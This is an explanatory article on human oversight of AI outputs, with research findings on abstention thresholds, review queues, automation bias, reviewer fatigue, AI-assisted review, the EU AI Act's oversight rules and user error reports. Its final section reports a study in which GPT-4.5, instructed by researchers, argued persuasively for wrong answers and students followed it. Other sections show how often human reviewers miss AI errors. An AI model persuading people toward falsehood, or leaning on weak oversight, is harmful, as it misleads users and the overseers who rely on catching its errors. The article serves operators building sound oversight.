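At 80% coverage, using the better score removes about a quarter of the errors. If an operator can accept only 10% errors, it raises the share of questions the system can answer from almost none to nearly half. The advantage depends on the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the error rate at 80% coverage was 39.5% using the model's verdict on its own answer and 37.5% using the answer's total log-probability.

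*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that researchers should compare abstaining systems at equal coverage (the share of questions answered), since any system can look accurate by answering only easy questions. For example, the newer of the two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA answered 48% of the questions, while the older answered 99%. A fair test would let the older model answer only the 48% it was most confident about.

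Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. These figures are more useful to an operator because the system will run at one point on the curve.

### Conformal thresholds

A risk-coverage curve comes from a limited number of labelled cases, so a threshold that gave 2% errors on them may give 3% on the next batch. Conformal methods allow for this uncertainty when they choose the threshold. The version Kotte studied works as follows:

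1. The operator scores a set of labelled cases that played no part in building the system.
2. Starting from the strictest threshold, the software computes the error rate among the cases it would release and adds a margin for luck.
3. If the total is under the chosen limit, the software loosens the threshold and tries again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The simplest margin is

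√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of labelled cases released at that threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 released cases and a δ of 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify a limit of 10%, the measured error rate then has to be 6.1% or less.

Certifying a strict limit takes many labelled cases. Under this formula, a 1% limit requires about 15,000 released cases, even if none of them is wrong. Another formula in Kotte's paper, which uses the variation in the measured errors, would require about 700.

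The result guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the true error rate among released outputs is under the limit. This guarantee holds only if the labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same source.

Other conformal methods give weaker guarantees. The guarantee in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) holds only on average over all the sets of labelled cases an operator might have drawn. An operator draws just one set, and an unlucky draw can produce a threshold that exceeds the limit without contradicting the theorem.

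No method can rescue a model that is wrong too often for the limit. If the model's error rate is μ and the limit is α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all cases, even if its score identifies every error perfectly. Kotte's example is a 72-billion-parameter model that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. Its error rate was 24%, so to meet a 10% limit it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% would have to abstain on at least 35.6%. Real scores are imperfect, so the actual shares would be higher.

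This calculation is useful to do first because it requires only an estimate of the error rate. It also helps explain why so few of Kotte's tests succeeded. At limits of 20% or lower, the best of three conformal methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit.

The guarantee doesn't hold when conditions change. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the limit, 14 of the 16 thresholds broke the limit. Adjusting the threshold after each case didn't fix this, although it cut violations from 60% to 4% when conditions changed gradually. However, Kotte's formula for the adjustment, as printed, lowers the required confidence after errors when it should raise it, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work.

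*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) bounds how much the average loss can rise when conditions change, for methods that limit that average over all cases. If a threshold keeps the average loss on the old cases within a limit α, the average loss on the new ones is at most α plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. Suppose a company limits its error rate to 2%, and then 10% of its requests start coming from a new product that the labelled cases didn't include. The distance is at most 0.1, so the error rate could reach about 12%. Resetting the threshold using labelled cases from the new mix restores the guarantee.

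A limit on the overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group of actions, even when nothing changes. If 5% of an agent's actions are payments, a system can keep total errors under 2% while getting 20% of the payments wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore sets a separate threshold for each role that a piece of information plays in an agent's tool call. Each role needs its own labelled cases, which may be hard to find for rare roles.

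### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains the system to estimate both the AI's and the reviewer's chance of error on each case. The methods described so far use only the AI's chance of error and treat the reviewer as equally good on every case, but a person may be excellent on some cases and worse than the model on others.

If the person will decide the case afresh, handing it over pays when

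*p*(AI wrong) − *p*(person wrong) > *c*/*L*.

With the same $5 and $200, escalating a case is worthwhile only if the person is at least 2.5 percentage points less likely to err than the model. If the model has a 20% chance of error on one case and the person has a 25% chance, the model should keep it. If the model has a 6% chance of error on another case and the person has a 1% chance, the person should get it. A system that escalated every case where the model's chance of error was above 10% would wrongly escalate the first case and leave the second with the model.

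To train a system that decides when to hand a case to a person, developers need past cases that record both the right answer and what a person decided. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs from earlier work. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier along with a rejector, a component that chooses which cases to hand over. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar train the parts together to improve the performance of the human and AI as a team, so the model can concentrate on cases that people find hard.

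The method assumes that people will decide at runtime as they did in the training records. This assumption can fail if experienced staff leave, the rules change or reviewers have less time per case. Telling people that the AI has abstained can also change their decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians left more conditions untreated when they were told this. Neither of the designs that Tan and colleagues describe limits how many cases people receive, so the operator still has to compare the expected number with the staff available.

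### Sizing the review queue

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises operators to convert every error rate into an expected number of cases. A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. The daily number of flags is

outputs × (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

For the check in the opening example, this gives 650 flags per 10,000 outputs. If the system produces 10,000 outputs a day and each review takes six minutes (which costs the $5 used above, at $50 an hour), reviewers need 65 hours a day. Ten people who each spend six hours a day reviewing can handle 600 cases, so the backlog grows by 50 cases a day.

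*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) and *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) both model the backlog in the same way:

backlog tomorrow = max(0, backlog today + new cases − capacity).

After 20 working days, the ten reviewers would have 1,000 cases waiting, and a new case would wait more than a day and a half. Staffing for exactly the average number of flags isn't enough either, because a busy day adds to the backlog, but reviewers can't use spare time on a quiet day to clear cases that haven't arrived. In the software team simulation, agents also escalate more often as unresolved problems build up in the code, so falling behind can create more work.

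Reducing false alarms is the best remedy, if possible, because 490 of the 650 flags are false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4% without catching fewer real mistakes would remove 98 flags a day and bring the queue within capacity.

Otherwise, the operator has to decide which cases to leave out. Raising the threshold removes the least risky ones, which works well if all errors cost about the same and all reviews take about as long. When they don't, it is better to rank cases by *prL* divided by the review time, which gives the expected saving per hour of review. Here are four invented cases:

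| | Chance of error | Reviewer catches | Loss | Minutes | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | 5% | 50% | $4,000 | 30 | $200 |
| Invoice total | 10% | 80% | $200 | 6 | $160 |
| Meeting summary | 40% | 80% | $10 | 5 | $38 |
| Claim the reviewer can't verify | 30% | 5% | $200 | 6 | $30 |

Reviewers should check the contract clause first, even though it is the least likely to be wrong. The meeting summary is the most likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth reviewing at $50 an hour, even if staff are available. The ranking also shows when to hire another reviewer, which is worthwhile if reviewing the cases left out would save more than $50 an hour.

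*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested a similar ranking, based on the chance of error, whether a review can help, the impact and the cost. When staff could review 20% of outputs, this ranking reduced people's exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by risk alone, but it left less risk after review. The benchmark assumes how much a review helps with each type of error, so the benefit may be larger or smaller if those assumptions are wrong.

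Cases that no one reviews must still be released or blocked. If blocking a case costs $20 and releasing an error costs $200, the operator should release cases with a chance of error below 10% and block the rest. A system that automatically releases any case after an hour in the queue does so regardless of the chance or cost of an error, and it releases the most unreviewed cases on the days when reviewers are busiest.

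The operator can also limit incoming work. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes an allowance for each person who submits AI-written material, with an extra cost for every submission beyond it. This keeps the reviewers' workload under a fixed cap, but a second queue can form among the submissions over the allowance.

For agents, Jarmak recommends settling in advance who decides each escalated case, what evidence they see, which actions pause while they decide and what lets the agent resume. If everything pauses, one doubtful case can hold up unrelated work. If the agent keeps working, it may change the file under review, so the system should also reject out-of-date approvals.

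### Sending people part of a case

Reviewers can also handle more cases if each one takes less work. Tan and colleagues propose having an AI assess every part of a case and a person assess only a few. They tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Language models scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A statistical model then combined these scores with human judgments on some of the aspects to predict the reviewers' average score.

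The obvious approach is to ask about the aspects where the AI and the reviewer are most likely to disagree, but this did poorly. An AI that always scores originality two points too high disagrees with reviewers on every paper, yet software can correct it by subtracting two. The researchers' rule favours aspects where the human judgment is hard to predict from the AI's scores and also matters to the final result. In its simplest form, it ranks each aspect by

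(effect on the final score)² × (variance in the human judgment that the AI's scores don't explain).

These are the average errors on the ten-point scale, with GPT-5-mini as the AI:

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini asked directly for a final score | 1.87 |
| GPT-5-mini's scores on ten aspects, statistically adjusted | about 0.70 |
| Human judgments on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
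| GPT-5-mini's scores plus human judgments on three aspects | 0.475 |

The system did as well with three human judgments as with all ten. The results with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were nearly as good. The average error was 0.08 to 0.14 higher when the two aspects to ask about were chosen for predicted disagreement than when the rule chose them.

With a budget of three, the rule picked the same aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance. In this test, therefore, choosing the doubtful parts of each paper individually worked no better than a fixed list of three questions would have.

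A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from those same reviews. When the researchers instead used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement over the AI alone that all ten gave.

Tan and colleagues don't claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer may have to read the whole paper to answer three questions about it. The method should save more time when the parts are separate, like the fields of an insurance claim.

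The AI alone judges any part that no person sees, and the rule can skip parts that rarely matter but are serious when they do. It never selected ethics for human review, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. The researchers recommend that people always judge such parts, which added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy. They also recommend that people fully review a random sample of cases to find errors in the parts they normally skip.

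## Having people review what is flagged

The worked examples on escalation often assumed that reviewers catch half of the errors, but people can catch far fewer. In one experiment described below, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in AI-written code. In another study, people with an AI assistant correctly answered only 21% of the questions that the same AI model got wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

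Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two the code had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

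Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking of their own:

| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the automatic check did | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
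| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two without passing through all of these stages.)

The largest loss came between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero.

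A reviewer needs evidence that would look different if the output were wrong. A good flag can supply some of that evidence by pointing to the likely fault.

Reviewers also need time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is probably time spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led them to catch the defects they missed.

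More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The skill gap is a problem for operators who use AI to let staff do work they couldn't do alone, because those staff may also be unable to judge the result.

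Reviewers need the authority to overrule the AI and should have no incentive to avoid doing so. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that nobody review an output if they benefit from its approval. They also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer with a daily quota has a reason to approve a case if approving it takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation.

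### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested for it with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told teachers that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. Teachers then gave their own grade.

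When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it gave grades that were on average 1.39 points from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought an AI had proposed it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

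The size of the error under both labels is at least as worrying. The proposed grade was three points off, and although the teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, their own grades were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Much of the problem therefore seems to be anchoring, where people's judgments shift toward a number they have already seen. A colleague's number has this effect too, and the AI label made it somewhat worse in one direction.

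The label had the largest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because teachers rated the grader's competence only after choosing their own grade.

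Real reviewers rarely get a list that marks every answer for them. The experiment measures how reluctant people are to overrule a grade when the error is easy to see. When errors are harder to see, teachers who are unsure might rely on the AI more, or they might look more closely.

### Fatigue and rare errors

Reviewers also get tired and learn to expect that nothing is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They connect it to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system handles more of the work, its operators get less practice at the task, so they are least prepared when the system fails.

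People who use AI every day describe something similar. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment, and one said they had checked an AI's work closely at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, although tests can miss many faults.

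The programming experiment suggests that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the real effect may be much smaller.

These experiments are also hard to apply to real queues because errors there can be much rarer. Two-thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect, whereas a reviewer in the opening example who handles 60 flagged cases a day would see about 15 real mistakes at a base rate of 2%, and only about two at 0.2%. None of the studies in this section followed reviewers through weeks of mostly correct cases, so their catch rates are probably too high for a queue like that.

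### Giving reviewers an AI assistant

An AI assistant could save reviewers time and point them to evidence, but it could also lead them to repeat its mistakes.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested this on published social science. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce a paper's results and look for errors in its code and data. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper or code themselves.

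| | People only | People with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant. The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the AI-led results are of little use for judging current models. The result for the assisted teams may be more relevant today, because they could ignore ChatGPT and still found fewer major errors. But the code they examined came from human researchers, so the experiment is evidence of how well people search for errors with AI help and doesn't directly measure how they review an AI's output.

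Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used newer models and far more cases. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on subjects such as cultural facts, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. They chose tasks on which models often fail. They gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 people through an online platform, three per question in each of three conditions, and counted the most common of the three answers as the human answer.

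In one condition, people worked alone. In another, they saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and answer the remaining questions.

The researchers then compared the human answers with those each model gave by itself. The last two rows follow from their published figures:

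| Share of questions people answered correctly | Alone | With the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, Sonnet's suggestions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Questions Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |

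With help, people did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. These two large changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely moved. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of model errors that people could correct fell by more than two-fifths, but an operator who looked only at overall accuracy would think the suggestions were almost harmless.

Working alone, these raters caught 36.7% of Sonnet's errors but gave wrong answers in about 24% of the cases Sonnet had gotten right. By the escalation formula in the previous section, replacing Sonnet's answer with theirs would help only when Sonnet's chance of error was above 39%, even if reviews were free. With Sonnet's suggestions, the threshold rises to 44%. Both thresholds assume that people do equally well on risky and safe cases. The raters were not specialists, and the threshold should be much lower for an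 expert reviewer.

AI help seems to have misled raters on one question, in which a user asks whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Raters had to pick which of two replies the user preferred. The replies make the same four points, but one ends with a question about whether they resemble what the user saw in a movie. The user had preferred that reply, and all three people who worked alone picked it. Both models picked the other one. Gemini's pre-filled answers stated that the user's message didn't mention a movie and that the reply contained an irrelevant reference. All three people who saw those answers picked the wrong reply, as did all three who saw Sonnet's suggestions. None of the raters saw the earlier conversation, where the movie had presumably come up.

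Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the questions about deceptive messages, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions, even though its method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people.

The study has important weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models they were compared with could on two of the datasets. On one of those, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. But on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, accuracy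 was over 30 points higher with each method.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), had less discouraging results. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the model's suggestion was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the 5-point gain was not statistically significant. People didn't become worse at correcting the model, but most of the benefit came from accepting answers that were already right.

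### Choosing between the person and the model

People are still useful as a check because they make different mistakes from the AI. On 12.7% of all questions in Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong, while on 15.5% Sonnet was right and they were wrong. A perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either has it, would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

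Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the formula for effective votes, a person and a model count as about 1.4 independent votes, and the two models count as about 1.25. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. An operator who wants a second opinion should therefore measure how many of the first model's errors a reviewer corrects, because a reviewer with higher overall accuracy may correct fewer of them.

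It is hard to know when to pick the person's answer over the model's. Shi and colleagues tried three routing rules. One picks the more confident side, another picks the person whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold, and the third uses both confidence scores to predict whether each side is right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human condition. Even when they kept only the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

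Some combinations did help. Across all the held-out questions, routing each question to either Sonnet or a person working alone raised accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%. Xu and colleagues' routers gained 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone, although in their study people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

The routers failed largely because confidence is a poor predictor of who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.73, and agreement among the human raters predicted theirs with an AUROC of 0.64. For 39 questions about unsafe household tasks that people got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so a router that relied on agreement kept Sonnet's answer.

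Another option is to send some types of cases to people and leave the rest to the AI. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and the reverse happened only once. An operator who cares most about preventing unsafe actions might accept those wrong refusals. But such patterns may not carry over to new tasks. Shi and colleagues gave a language model routing rules based on Xu and colleagues' findings, and its routing did no better than using the AI alone.

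### When the AI withholds its advice

If wrong advice misleads reviewers, a system could hide its low-confidence advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, who treated patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which require different treatments. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. Clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each hidden prediction.

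These are the results for the conditions on which the system withheld its advice or would have done so:

| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained, unneeded treatments returned to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as they were with wrong advice. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

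Clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a condition when the AI did not report on it. They had confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean this, and the form asked them about every condition separately. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, compared with 2 points among those who had. The study did not test that difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

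An operator who uses abstention should count missed problems separately from false alarms, because only one of the two improved in this study, and a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

### Remedies and their costs

Reviewers can make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer doesn't anchor their judgment. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance. They recommend testing the decide-first approach on cases where the model is confident but wrong, which their own study didn't do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

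A reviewer who decides first also has to do the whole task for every case. Disagreements then need further review, and there would be many of them. In Shi and colleagues' data, one side was right and the other wrong on 28% of questions, and Sonnet was wrong in slightly under half of those. But the disagreements would expose at least 36.7% of Sonnet's errors. The method works much better when an independent answer is quick to give, such as a grade or a yes-or-no decision, than when the task is to write a long report.

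Showing evidence without a verdict takes less work from the reviewer. According to Shi and colleagues, a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. The study covered one kind of task, and the method is harder to use when the flagged output is itself a conclusion. Software could turn the claim "The museum opened in 1911" into the question "When did the museum open?" and show the reviewer the museum's history page, but reading the page takes longer than approving a date. If the model that made the claim also picks the sources, it may pick the page its error came from.

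Operators can plant known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a reviewer who misses some should take a break, change tasks or get more training. The closest evidence comes from the programming experiment, where participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the gain. Participants were also just as confident as before about the defects they missed.

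Planted errors take up reviewing time. If a reviewer catches half of them, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 planted errors. At six minutes each and $50 an hour, this costs $500 per reviewer. At three a day, it also takes more than six weeks, and the reviewer's habits may change in that time. Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones will make reviewers look better than they are. The system must also never release a planted error to a customer.

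The simplest response to fatigue is to limit workload. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks and splitting long jobs into shifts, again without testing them. Clearing the 650 daily flags in the earlier example takes 11 people if each reviews for six hours a day and 17 if the operator limits reviewing to four hours, although the reviewers can do other work for the rest of the day. More time per case may not help by itself, since Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people took did not consistently make them more accurate.

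An operator could also watch for signs of reviewer fatigue, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the data could end up in performance reviews. Reviewers who know that short reviews count against them can also leave a case open without reading it.

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received such a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But noticing that an AI is sometimes wrong is much easier than finding the case where it is wrong. Megalokonomou, who worked on the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team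 is developing training for teachers on this.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education, including AI that grades students. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

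- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

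Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the date that applies to them in the latest amended text of the Act.

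Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Mitchell and colleagues criticise oversight rules in general for including little about whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. A company could give its reviewers a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors. To know how well they do, it would have to measure their catch rate on cases where it already knows the right answer.

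## Collecting flags from users, staff and people affected

Assigned reviewers mostly see outputs that a check has already flagged. In the opening example, the checks miss 40 wrong outputs. If anyone notices them, it will probably be someone whose job isn't to look for errors, such as a user, an employee working with the output, or a person the system made a decision about.

| How they report it | Who can see the error | How soon | Why they may stay silent |
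|---|---|---|---|
| Report button or rating | A user who knows the subject or checks the answer | Within seconds, or after months | They don't notice, or reporting takes too long |
| Staff override | An employee who uses the output in their work | Often before it does harm | Fixing the error is quicker than reporting it |
| Appeal | The person the decision affects | When they learn of the decision | They don't know they can appeal, or the error favours them |
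| Incident report | Anyone who sees the harm or a near miss | Usually after the harm | They fear blame, or can't tell whether the AI caused it |

A thumbs-down takes one click, but it doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or too long. A form with a space for the reason gives staff more information, though fewer people will finish it.

When staff override an AI's output, the record of its error is easily lost. A claims handler who sees that an AI has misread a date can simply type in the right one. The customer gets the correct result, but the developer never hears about the error unless the software saves both the AI's date and the correction. Saving both turns each correction into a flag with no extra effort from the handler. Edits are an imperfect record of errors, though, because some are only a matter of taste and staff may not have read the outputs they left unedited.

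Incident reports tend to come late, but they can describe problems that no single user would see, such as an error that passed through several systems. The employee who approved the output often has the most reason not to report a problem, despite knowing the most about what happened.

### Whether users notice

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), of Google and the Ad Council (a nonprofit that runs public-service campaigns), report the results in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Habits may have changed since the survey.

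The researchers also asked people whether, why and how they check generative AI's output, and got 890 usable answers. Of these respondents, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. The 75% is 669 people, less than half of the full sample, since many of the others didn't use generative AI.

A quarter of the 890 people said they compare the output with other sources. They mostly use search engines and websites, including the links the AI provides, and a few compare several AI tools. People who don't check said their tasks weren't important, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would waste the time they had saved. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

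These are self-reported habits, and someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say they check sometimes. People who check also often miss the error, as the programming experiment in the previous section showed. In the survey, 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for such signs may skip checking when errors are hard to spot.

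In another part of the survey, people marked phrases they liked or disliked in sample messages about AI. They preferred reminders to check results and invitations to give feedback over general warnings that AI can be wrong. That is a reason to put the report button where people will see it, but people who like an invitation may still not fill in a report, which takes much more effort.

Some people said they checked the AI's answers at first but stopped once they came to trust it. This is reasonable only if they could tell whether the answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people can tell when an AI is right. University students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, GPT-4.5. The researchers told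 the assistant which answer to argue for.

In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the rest got no feedback.

In the third experiment, the fifth question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it:

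| Assistant's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad assistant. Without it, they followed the bad assistant at least as often as the good one. (The difference between 38% and 48% isn't statistically significant, as each group had only about 40 to 60 students.)

Students' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, the always-wrong assistant won 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the second, where nobody got feedback, the share it won showed no consistent change.

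Feedback can also make a rare error harder to notice. When the assistant gave wrong advice, students who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had received the same good advice without confirmation. The feedback had taught them how reliable the assistant usually was, but not how to recognize the one case where it was wrong. As a model improves, its users may therefore report a smaller share of the errors that remain.

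The experiments also suggest that operators can't rely much on user ratings. In the first two experiments, students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been wrong. With feedback, the averages were 3.0 for an assistant that was right in all of the first four conversations, 4.6 for one that was right in half and 5.6 for one that was always wrong. Without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so students couldn't distinguish an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong.

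Real users may do better, because the researchers chose hard questions and told students not to look anything up. They also instructed GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as it could, though a model without that instruction can sound just as convincing when it makes a mistake.

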